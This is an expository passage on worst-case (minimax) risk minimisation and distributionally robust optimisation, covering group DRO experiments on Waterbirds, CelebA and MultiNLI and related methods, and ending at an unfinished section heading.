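# Minimising worst-case risk over a family of domains

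## The worst-case objective and where its difficulty comes from

Worst-case risk minimisation is a method in statistics and machine learning for choosing a predictor that has to work under varied conditions. Standard training produces the predictor with the smallest average error on the available data. In the worst-case approach, the analyst specifies the conditions a predictor may meet and chooses the predictor whose error under its worst condition is smallest. The difference matters most when a model is used outside the setting it was trained in. For example, a model that reads medical scans may be trained on data from a few hospitals and then used at others with different scanners and patients. A low average error across the training hospitals does not guarantee a low error at any one of the new hospitals.

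Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, recall a well-known failure of this kind. An image-recognition model could not classify cows on a beach because it had learned to rely on backgrounds such as grassy fields. The background is a *spurious feature*, meaning it predicts the label in some settings but not in others. Relying on it lowers the average error as long as most cows in the data stand on grass.

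### The objective

A *domain* is a probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its label, such as the scans and diagnoses of one hospital. Many papers use the word "environment" for the same thing. A *loss* $\ell(f(x), y)$ is a number that measures how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the true label is $y$; in classification it is often 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of a predictor on a domain is its expected loss there:

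$$R_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

With the 0–1 loss, risk is simply the error rate.

Standard training uses *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which pools the examples from all training domains and minimises their average loss. Each domain therefore counts in proportion to its number of examples. A hospital that contributes ten times as many scans as another has ten times the weight in the average.

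The worst-case approach needs one more ingredient, a *family of domains* $\mathcal{U}$ that the predictor must withstand. The objective is then

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{D \in \mathcal{U}}\ R_D(f).$$

The *inner maximum* is the problem of finding the worst domain for a fixed predictor, and its value is that predictor's worst-case risk. The *outer minimum* is the problem of finding the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk. If the family is infinite, there may be no worst domain, and the supremum (the least upper bound on the risks) replaces the maximum. Researchers in optimisation call the whole problem *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) and the family an uncertainty set or ambiguity set.

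An example in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) shows that the two rules can disagree. The choice is between two predictors. The steady predictor errs on 30% of cases in every domain. The uneven predictor makes no errors in half of the domains and errs on 50% of cases in the other half. The figures below assume that every domain contributes the same amount of data.

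| Predictor | Error on half the domains | Error on the other half | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Uneven | 0% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

ERM selects the uneven predictor because its average error is 25%, compared with 30% for the steady one. The worst-case rule selects the steady predictor. For a yes-or-no label, 50% error is no better than tossing a coin, so ERM's choice is useless in half of the domains. ERM would still select the uneven predictor if the bad domains were in the majority, as long as they made up less than 60% of the total.

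The worst-case choice also gives something up, namely perfect performance on half of the domains and five percentage points on average. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that worst-case training tends to be overly conservative, because the worst outcomes are unlikely in practice. As a compromise, they propose treating the test domain as a random draw and minimising the level that a predictor's risk stays at or below with a chosen probability $\alpha$. In the example above, the uneven predictor is better at $\alpha = 0.5$, where its level is 0%, and the steady predictor is better at every higher $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ recovers the worst-case problem, except that it ignores domains with probability zero.

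### Origins in decision theory and robust optimisation

The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. According to a biography from the University of St Andrews, he introduced the minimisation of maximum risk in his first paper on the statistical decision problem, published in 1939; scholars disagree about how much John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games influenced the idea. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) presents the mature form of the rule. The statistician knows a class of distributions that contains the true one, and a loss for each combination of a true distribution and a decision. The risk of a decision rule is its expected loss plus the expected cost of collecting observations. A *minimax* rule is one whose largest risk over the class is as small as possible. Wald thought it a reasonable choice, in general, when the statistician has no prior probabilities over the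 class. With such probabilities, one could minimise average risk instead.

Wald also showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax rule minimises average risk for one particular prior, the "least favourable" one. Wald's 1949 paper, which has the same title as the book, proves that minimax rules exist under weak conditions by using theorems about two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In this case, the statistician picks a rule and an imagined opponent picks the distribution.

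Optimisation researchers reached similar formulas by a different route. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), describes two lines of work. In robust optimisation, which A. L. Soyster proposed in 1973, the planner specifies a set of possible values for the unknown quantities, without probabilities, and prepares for the worst one. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) keeps the probabilities but treats the distribution itself as uncertain. Researchers usually trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

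In Wald's setting, the statistician observes data from the same distribution that determines the loss. This does not carry over to machine learning across domains, where a predictor deployed at a new hospital may have to work without any examples from it.

### Mixtures of a finite list

The inner maximum is easy to compute when the family consists of $m$ listed domains $D_1, \dots, D_m$ and all their mixtures. Mixtures matter because a future test set may combine the same patient groups in new proportions. Although there are infinitely many mixtures, checking the $m$ listed domains is enough to find the maximum.

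The reason is that risk is linear in the distribution. To draw an example from a mixture $Q = \sum_i q_i D_i$, where the weights $q_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1, one first picks domain $i$ with probability $q_i$ and then draws from $D_i$. The expected loss is therefore

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i\, R_{D_i}(f),$$

a weighted average of the $m$ separate risks. No weighted average exceeds the largest number in it, and putting all the weight on the worst domain attains that number. Hence

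$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{i} q_i R_{D_i}(f) = \max_{i}\ R_{D_i}(f).$$

If the risks on three hospitals are 10%, 20% and 40%, an equal mixture has a risk of 23.3%, and no mixture has a risk above 40%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use this fact in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to reduce worst-case training over all mixtures of labelled groups to minimising the largest of a few group losses. This method is known as group DRO.

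The same linearity limits that protection. Suppose a spurious feature agrees with the label in 70% of cases in one training domain and 90% in another. The rate of agreement is also an expected value, so it lies between 70% and 90% in every mixture of the two. A test domain where the feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time is not such a mixture, so a low maximum risk over the training domains does not guarantee low risk there.

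### Why the family is an assumption

The largest possible family may seem safest, but if it includes every domain, the worst-case objective gives no reason to prefer one classifier with fixed yes-or-no labels to another. For any such classifier, there is a domain in which the true label is always the opposite of the one it predicts, so its worst-case error is 100%. Randomising the predictions can reduce the worst-case error to 50% at best, which a coin toss achieves without using any data.

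The family must therefore be restricted, and Krueger and colleagues conclude that the choice of family encodes assumptions about which test domains might occur. One common assumption is *covariate shift*, in which the frequency of inputs may change but the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. Causal approaches instead assume that the mechanism producing the label stays fixed while outside interventions change the inputs. Another option is to include every distribution within some distance of the training data. Dwork and colleagues assume only that some available predictor does tolerably well on all the domains, for instance with at most 30% error, and make no assumption about how the domains relate to each other.

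A family can be too broad as well as too narrow. Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so a family defined only by such quantities always contains implausible distributions. Sagawa and colleagues warn that broad families can produce overly pessimistic models because they are trained for worst cases that would never arise.

In one experiment, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) estimated the worst-case risk of several classifiers over all the target domains compatible with its stated assumptions. Two classifiers kept performing well throughout this family, but another, which used different inputs, reached an error of 90% in its worst target domain. Such a calculation can expose a dangerous predictor before anyone deploys it, but the good results for the other two are only as reliable as the assumptions that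 defined the family.

### Three sources of difficulty

Even with a sensible family, the objective can be out of reach for reasons that call for different remedies.

A learner usually has data from only some of the domains in the family. Eastwood and colleagues point out that the worst-case problem is then impossible to solve without restrictions on how domains may differ, regardless of computing power. In the two-predictor example, suppose the learner samples only domains where the uneven predictor is perfect, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening with five domains drawn at random. Both ERM and the worst-case rule on the sampled domains will then choose the uneven predictor. If the bad domains made up only 1% of the family, five random draws would miss them all about 95% of the time. Dwork and colleagues give a general theorem on how many sampled domains suffice.

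The inner maximum is a source of difficulty when the analyst can describe the family but cannot find its worst member. If the family is infinite and is not just the set of mixtures of a short list, the maximum ranges over whole probability distributions. Kuhn and colleagues call this "nature's subproblem" and regard it as the feature that distinguishes distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) from other kinds of optimisation. It typically has infinitely many unknowns, because a distribution over continuous inputs can place its probability in infinitely many ways. A mathematical reformulation sometimes makes the problem manageable, but often does not for deep neural networks. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) considers families containing every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the training distribution, and describes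 the exact problem as intractable for deep networks when that distance is arbitrary.

The same paper notes that formal verification of deep networks is NP-hard in general. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. An algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers expect that none exists. NP-hardness describes a problem's hardest instances, so particular instances may still be easy.

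**The outer minimum.** Finding the best predictor can be hard even when computing the maximum is trivial. With $k$ known domains, a given classifier's worst-case error is simply the largest of its $k$ error rates. But Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, prove that finding a near-optimal classifier that gives one fixed label to each input is computationally hard in general, even when the learner knows all the distributions exactly and can carry out ERM efficiently. The difficulty lies in choosing the labels, because the domains in their construction disagree about the right label for the same input, so a choice that reduces error in one domain increases it in another.

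These difficulties can occur together. A learner may lack data from the domains that matter, be unable to search the family for those domains, and also face a hard minimisation over predictors.

### Noisy domains and regret

The objective also has a problem that better computation would not fix. Some domains are harder than others for every predictor. One hospital may have old scanners or unreliable diagnoses, so that even the best possible model errs often. Such a domain can determine the maximum risk by itself, so that the risks on the other domains have no effect on the objective.

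Suppose there are two hospitals and two candidate predictors, $f$ and $g$. At the noisy hospital, $f$ has an error of 40% and $g$ has an error of 42%. At the clean hospital, $f$ has an error of 30% and $g$ has an error of 2%. The worst-case rule selects $f$ because its highest error is 40%, compared with 42% for $g$. Choosing $f$ over $g$ lowers the error by two percentage points at the noisy hospital but raises it by 28 at the clean one.

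*Regret* corrects for this. The regret of a predictor on a domain is its risk there minus the lowest risk achievable on that domain:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_D(f) = R_D(f) - \min_{f'} R_D(f').$$

If $f$ and $g$ are the only candidates, the largest regret of $f$ is 28 points, at the clean hospital, and that of $g$ is 2 points, at the noisy one, so minimising the maximum regret selects $g$. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) constructs a similar case with two distributions, in which the DRO choice has a worst regret of 0.21 and the regret-based choice 0.03. Some later work, such as *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023), calls regret "excess risk" because "regret" has another meaning in online learning.

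The correction is exact in a common regression model. Let the outcome in domain $e$ be $Y = f_e(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero given $X$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, and suppose $f_e$ is among the available predictors. The mean squared error of any $f$ in that domain is $\mathbb{E}[(f_e(X) - f(X))^2] + \sigma_e^2$. No predictor can remove the term $\sigma_e^2$, but regret subtracts it. As *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) explains, the predictor with the smallest maximum regret therefore does not depend on the noise variances, whereas the domain with the largest noise variance can dominate the maximum squared error.

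Some evidence suggests that minimising regret can help even when the goal is to reduce risk itself. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) studies how to compress data from several domains into a few dimensions. In its simulations with five source domains and unequal noise, minimising the worst-case regret approximately recovered the solution for noise-free data. The worst-case objective that does not subtract each domain's best achievable value gave a higher worst-case reconstruction error.

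Minimising worst-case regret is a different goal from minimising worst-case risk, and not always a better one. In the example of Dwork and colleagues, the steady predictor has a regret of 30 points on the domains where the uneven one is perfect, while the uneven predictor's largest regret is 20 points. The regret rule therefore selects the uneven predictor, as ERM does, and accepts 50% error in half of the domains. Whether that is right depends on whether those domains are unavoidably difficult or just badly served, and on whether a patient there is better off with 30% error than with 50%. Agarwal and Zhang themselves give a case in which the DRO choice arguably strikes the better balance. Using regret also requires estimating the lowest achievable risk on every domain.

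### Surrogates

When researchers cannot compute or minimise the worst-case risk, they instead minimise a computable objective called a *surrogate*. Some surrogates are upper bounds on the worst-case risk, so a low value guarantees that the worst-case risk is also low. However, a loose bound may be high for every useful predictor and so give little guidance. Other surrogates lack this guarantee, and researchers justify them with extra assumptions or experiments.

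A *proxy regulariser* is a surrogate that adds to the average loss a penalty meant to lower the risk on unseen domains. Krueger and colleagues, for example, penalise the variance of the risks across training domains. In the two-predictor example, with equal shares of data from both kinds of domain, the steady predictor has zero variance and the uneven one has a variance of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. Adding $\beta$ times the variance to the average risk gives a score of 0.30 for the steady predictor and $0.25 + 0.0625\beta$ for the uneven one. The penalty reproduces the worst-case choice when $\beta$ is above 0.8 and the ERM choice when it is below. Neither the average nor the variance determines which $\beta$ to use. If the training data came only from the easy half, both predictors would have zero variance, so no value of $\beta$ would change the choice.

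## Group DRO on the Waterbirds images

In group DRO, the worst-case risk is the largest of a few group risks. The learner does not know these risks, so it minimises a surrogate, the largest of the groups' average training losses. Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues on the Waterbirds dataset show that this surrogate can fail when a group is small and the model is a large neural network, and that fairly simple changes to training fix much of the problem.

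### The images and the groups

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset in which the background is a deliberate spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues started from a public collection of bird photographs annotated with each bird's species and exact outline. They labelled seabirds (gulls, pelicans, puffins) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes) as "waterbirds" and every other species as "landbirds". They then cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds are on land backgrounds.

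The two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land, while roughly 3,500 show a landbird on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

Choosing the groups requires prior knowledge, because somebody has to suspect that the background could mislead the model and then record the background of every training image. Other methods need no group labels and protect every sufficiently large subgroup. The model does not receive the group at test time. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which provides enough images to measure accuracy in the rare groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting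 each group by its share of the training set.

They also used two existing datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictory sentences often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so negation predicts contradiction. Three labels, with and without negation, give six groups. The smallest, in which the second sentence contains a negation and follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples.

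### The algorithm

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the model and $L_g(\theta)$ for its average loss on group $g$. Writing the maximum over mixtures of the groups gives the algorithm continuous weights to adjust:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues alternates between raising the weights of groups with high loss and improving the model under the current weights. Each iteration has three steps:

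1. Choose a group $g$ uniformly at random and draw a training example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size. Then divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
3. Move the parameters a small distance against the gradient of the loss, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

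Suppose all four Waterbirds groups have weight 0.25 and $\eta_q = 0.1$. The algorithm samples an image of a waterbird on land, and the model's loss on it is 2.0. The group's weight becomes $0.25 \times e^{0.2} \approx 0.305$. The four weights then sum to 1.055, so the algorithm divides each by this sum, which gives 0.289 for waterbirds on land and 0.237 for each other group. It then multiplies the gradient for this image by 0.289.

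A single draw changes the weights only slightly, but the changes accumulate. If the loss stayed at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and at 0.05 for the other groups, ten draws from each group would raise the weight of waterbirds on land from 25% to about 70%. As the model improves on these images, their loss falls and their weight stops growing relative to the rest.

An earlier version of group DRO selected the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version updates gradually instead of jumping between groups, and it takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training. In practice, they process examples in batches.

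### What theory guarantees

For convex losses, the algorithm provably approaches the smallest possible worst-group risk. Suppose that the loss is convex in $\theta$ and lies between 0 and $b$, that its gradients have length at most $s$, and that the parameters range over a convex set whose members have length at most $r$. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the parameters over $T$ iterations. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected amount by which the worst-group risk of $\bar\theta$ exceeds the optimum is at most

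$$2m\,\sqrt{\frac{10}{T}\left(r^2 s^2 + b^2 \log m\right)}.$$

Halving this bound takes four times as many iterations. The theorem assumes that every iteration draws a fresh example from the group's true distribution. Because the algorithm reuses the same 56 images, the theorem bounds the loss on those images, not the risk on new ones.

Later work has refined the convex theory. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2025) shows that fewer samples suffice when the groups satisfy an additional condition. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats the case where each group's data stay with a separate worker, such as a hospital that cannot pool its records with others. After $T$ rounds of updates, each worker's model is within order $\sqrt{(\log m)/T}$ of the optimum.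 Earlier guarantees covered only an average of all the models, which no worker holds.

Neural networks have nonconvex losses, so the guarantees for them are much weaker. Some guarantees concern *stationary points*, where no small change to the parameters or group weights improves the objective at a rate above a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, bound the number of examples needed to find one. For objectives that are smooth and linear in the group weights, as in group DRO with a smooth loss, the bound grows as $\varepsilon^{-6}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 64. A stationary point may still have a worst-group risk far above the optimum.

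Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove something stronger for a much smaller model. A single neuron computes $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, a weighted sum of its inputs followed by a fixed function such as $\sigma(t) = \max\{0, t\}$. Even with one group, finding a neuron whose squared loss is within a constant factor of the best is NP-hard if the data can be arbitrary. Cao and colleagues assume that extreme inputs are rare in every group and that the inputs vary enough in all directions. They then give an efficient algorithm whose weights $\hat w$ satisfy

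$$\|\hat w - w_*\|^2 \le C \cdot \mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon,$$

where $w_*$ is the neuron with the smallest worst-case objective, $\mathrm{OPT}$ is its loss on its worst group, and $C$ is a constant. The labels may contain arbitrary errors. According to the paper, this is the first efficient algorithm with a proof for this setting. The networks in the Waterbirds experiments have millions of parameters in many layers, so for them the evidence is empirical.

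### Why the worst-case objective needs regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI, with both networks pretrained on other data. After long training with the usual settings, the networks classify practically every training example correctly. ERM and group DRO then have almost the same objective, because when every training loss is close to zero, so are the average loss and the maximum group loss. The differences between groups appear only on new examples.

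The researchers therefore tried two ways to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. An *L2 penalty* adds $\lambda \|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which discourages large parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. *Early stopping* ends training after a few passes through the data. They stopped after one pass for the image datasets, instead of the standard 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA, and after three passes for MultiNLI instead of 20. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

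| Training | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
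| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, group DRO gains nothing on CelebA and less than one point on MultiNLI. Waterbirds does not quite fit the explanation, since group DRO is 17 points ahead there even though both models classify every training image correctly. This may be because the training loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the group weights can still influence which of the many perfectly fitting models training arrives at.

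Regularisation forces the model to make errors on the training data, and the objective determines which groups they affect. On Waterbirds with the strong L2 penalty, ERM classifies only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, while group DRO classifies 97.5% of them correctly. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this advantage carries over to new images.

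Regularisation alone reduces accuracy on the rare groups. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 60.0% to 21.3% with the penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping, so the gaps of 63 and 79 points in those rows overstate group DRO's advantage over a sensibly tuned ERM baseline. Sagawa and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tuning the penalty and the stopping time separately for each method, choosing the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. ERM then reached 63.7% and group DRO 91.4%, a gap of about 28 points.

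Jeong, Kahng and Kim reproduced the result with the strong penalty in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), using five runs per method. Mean worst-group accuracy was 23.5% for ERM and 84.1% for group DRO on Waterbirds, and 39.2% and 85.7% on CelebA. However, stronger L2 penalties did not help BERT on MultiNLI, where the improvement came from early stopping.

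### Allowing for the size of a group

Even with the strong penalty, the surrogate is more accurate for some groups than for others. In the group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy drops by 15.4 points between training and test images in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses therefore conceal unequal risks. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

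$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. The square root has the same form as in standard bounds on the difference between training loss and risk. The best value of $C$ for Waterbirds was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 to the loss of the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The model must therefore fit the small group more closely before another group becomes the worst.

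On Waterbirds, the adjustment raises worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy falls from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps differ less between groups, worst-group accuracy rises only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting $C = 4$ overcorrects on Waterbirds and lowers accuracy in the larger groups. The adjustment would have no effect in ERM, because adding a constant to the average loss does not change which model minimises it.

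### How much the worst-case objective contributes

The group DRO algorithm samples all groups equally often and shifts weight towards groups with high loss. With $\eta_q = 0$ the weights never change, so the algorithm reduces to ERM on balanced groups. Comparing group DRO with balanced training therefore indicates how much the worst-case objective contributes beyond balanced sampling.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a difference. For convex losses, and under mild conditions, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights makes the group DRO solution a minimiser of the weighted average loss, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Suppose there are two groups and three candidate models, whose losses on the groups are $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.6)$. The third has the smallest worst-group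 loss, 0.6. But under any weights, one of the first two has an average loss of at most 0.5, so minimising a weighted average never selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues construct a similar case with a continuous parameter, in which group DRO attains a worst-case loss of 0.6 and minimising any weighted average gives 1.0.

In their experiments, balancing achieves most of the improvement on the two image datasets and none of it on MultiNLI. The figures are worst-group test accuracies in per cent, after separate tuning.

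| Dataset | ERM | Balanced groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On Waterbirds, balancing accounts for 24 of the 28 points. Part of the rest may come from the group-size adjustment, which only the group DRO models could use. On MultiNLI, balanced training apparently gives too much weight to one rare group, fitting it almost perfectly and neglecting others. Equal weights suit groups that are equally hard to learn, whereas group DRO reduces a group's weight once the model has learned it.

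In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared specialised methods with balancing classes or groups, either by reweighting the examples or by discarding some from the larger groups. Both ways of balancing matched the best published methods, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

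This last finding points to a weakness in the Waterbirds evidence. Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird in their validation set equally between the two backgrounds, which made model selection more reliable than it would normally be. A validation set a quarter the size of the training set, with the same proportions, would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so one image would change that group's accuracy by about seven percentage points. They acknowledge that tuning on such a set would be harder and noisier.

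*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers an explanation for linear classifiers that place the boundary between the classes to leave the widest possible margin. The most extreme examples determine this boundary. When extreme values are common enough (the distribution has "heavy tails"), a large group will contain more extreme examples than a small one and pull the boundary towards the spurious feature. Cutting all groups to the same size removes this imbalance. The analysis does not extend directly to deep networks.

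### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes deep feature reweighting (DFR), an alternative that takes even less computation. DFR trains a network by ordinary ERM, then retrains only the last layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. The idea is that the ERM-trained network already recognises the bird as well as the background, but gives the background too much influence on the final decision.

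Jeong and colleagues compared these approaches on eight datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for three of them and the mean over all eight.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 72.3 | 67.8 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 91.0 | 90.4 | 68.5 | 66.2 |
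| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 67.4 |

All four alternatives to ERM improve the mean by 9 to 11 points, and group DRO has no clear advantage over the other three. Its strongest result is again on MultiNLI. DFR has the highest accuracy of the five methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, but on the image dataset NICO++ it falls to 23.7%, below ERM's 37.6%. Group DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds is 13 points below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. The two studies used different training and tuning procedures, which evidently can matter as much as the choice of method.

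High worst-group accuracy also does not prove that a model has stopped using the spurious feature. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on realistic medical data, DFR can improve worst-group accuracy but still leave the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

The worst-case objective has a demonstrable effect of its own when groups differ in difficulty, as in MultiNLI. On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the benefit comes from knowing each example's group and giving rare groups more weight, which several simpler methods also do.

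### Wrong groups and changes within groups

All of these methods depend on the right grouping. Sagawa and colleagues tested a flawed grouping on CelebA by replacing gender with lipstick-wearing, a related attribute, and adding four irrelevant attributes such as glasses and smiling. With the two hair colours, this made 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% under the correct grouping and 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO can therefore tolerate some misspecification if one attribute is a good substitute for the real one. It can also be uncertain which group an example belongs to. According to Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Ghosal and Li addressed this in 2023 with probabilistic group membership.

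Even a correct grouping does not help if the groups themselves change. Group DRO allows for new proportions of the same groups, but it assumes that each group's training examples represent that group at test time, which is doubtful for a group of 56 images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tests this assumption by changing the smallest group. In its version of CelebA, the blond men in the training set have no glasses and those in the test set do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8% on this version, compared with 89.3% on the original data.

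Their remedy is to enlarge the family. They place a set of nearby distributions around each group's distribution, and the new family contains all mixtures of distributions from these sets. They measure nearness by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far one must move examples to turn one distribution into another. Each example may move only a limited distance, which they measure in the network's representation of the image just before the last layer rather than in pixels. The limit is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so it is larger for smaller groups, and about eight times as large for the smallest Waterbirds group as for the largest.

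The exact maximum over this family is difficult to compute, so Jo and colleagues minimise an upper bound. In this bound, the representation of each training image can move to the worst point within the limit, even if no real image has that representation. They add one step to the group DRO algorithm. Before updating the group's weight, they move the representation in the direction that increases the loss and bring it back within the limit if it has gone too far. One such move only approximates the worst point, so the loss minimised in training can be lower than the bound.

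On the altered CelebA data, this method reaches a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, 12 points above group DRO but 18 points below its result on the original data. Last-layer retraining reaches 50.3%. Jo and colleagues also altered Waterbirds so that the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. The difference there was small, 93.7% against 91.7% for group DRO.

Both methods did better on this altered version of Waterbirds than on the original because the original mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. Correcting the labels in the original data raises group DRO from 90.6% to 94.1% and the new method from 90.8% to 95.1%. On the uncorrected data, six methods in the comparison score between 89.0% and 90.8%. The label errors have a larger effect than the choice among these methods, so small differences on the uncorrected benchmark are weak evidence of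 which method is best.

Konti and colleagues enlarge the family in a similar way for groups that drift over time or that the training data represent poorly. Their algorithm replaces the fixed limit with a penalty for moving an example, and searches for the point where the loss minus this penalty is highest. It then updates the group weights and the model as in group DRO. Jung, Lee and colleagues, in *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes*, propose to learn the size of each group's ambiguity set, since some groups are more likely to change than others.

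Jeong and colleagues question a different assumption, that a single classifier can serve all groups. Their network has shared layers and a separate final layer, or "head", for each of the $m$ groups. The objective is the sum of each head's risk on its own group plus a multiple of the largest of the $m^2$ risks from applying every head to every group. The group is unknown at test time, so the network averages the heads' outputs. With the strong L2 penalty, worst-group accuracy rises from 84.1% to 86.3% on Waterbirds, a gain about as large as the variation between runs, and from 85.7% to 89.4% on CelebA. Over the eight datasets, the mean rises from 67.4% to 69.5%. Several heads trained separately with the ordinary group DRO objective reach only 67.8%, so most of the gain comes from the larger set of risks rather than the additional heads.

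## Why a known list of domains can still be hard

In group DRO, the inner maximum is trivial to compute because it only compares a few group losses. Small groups and the nonconvex losses of neural networks complicated the Waterbirds experiments. Larsen and colleagues proved that the worst-case problem can be hard even without these two complications and with fully known domains.

### Two domains from each row of a matrix

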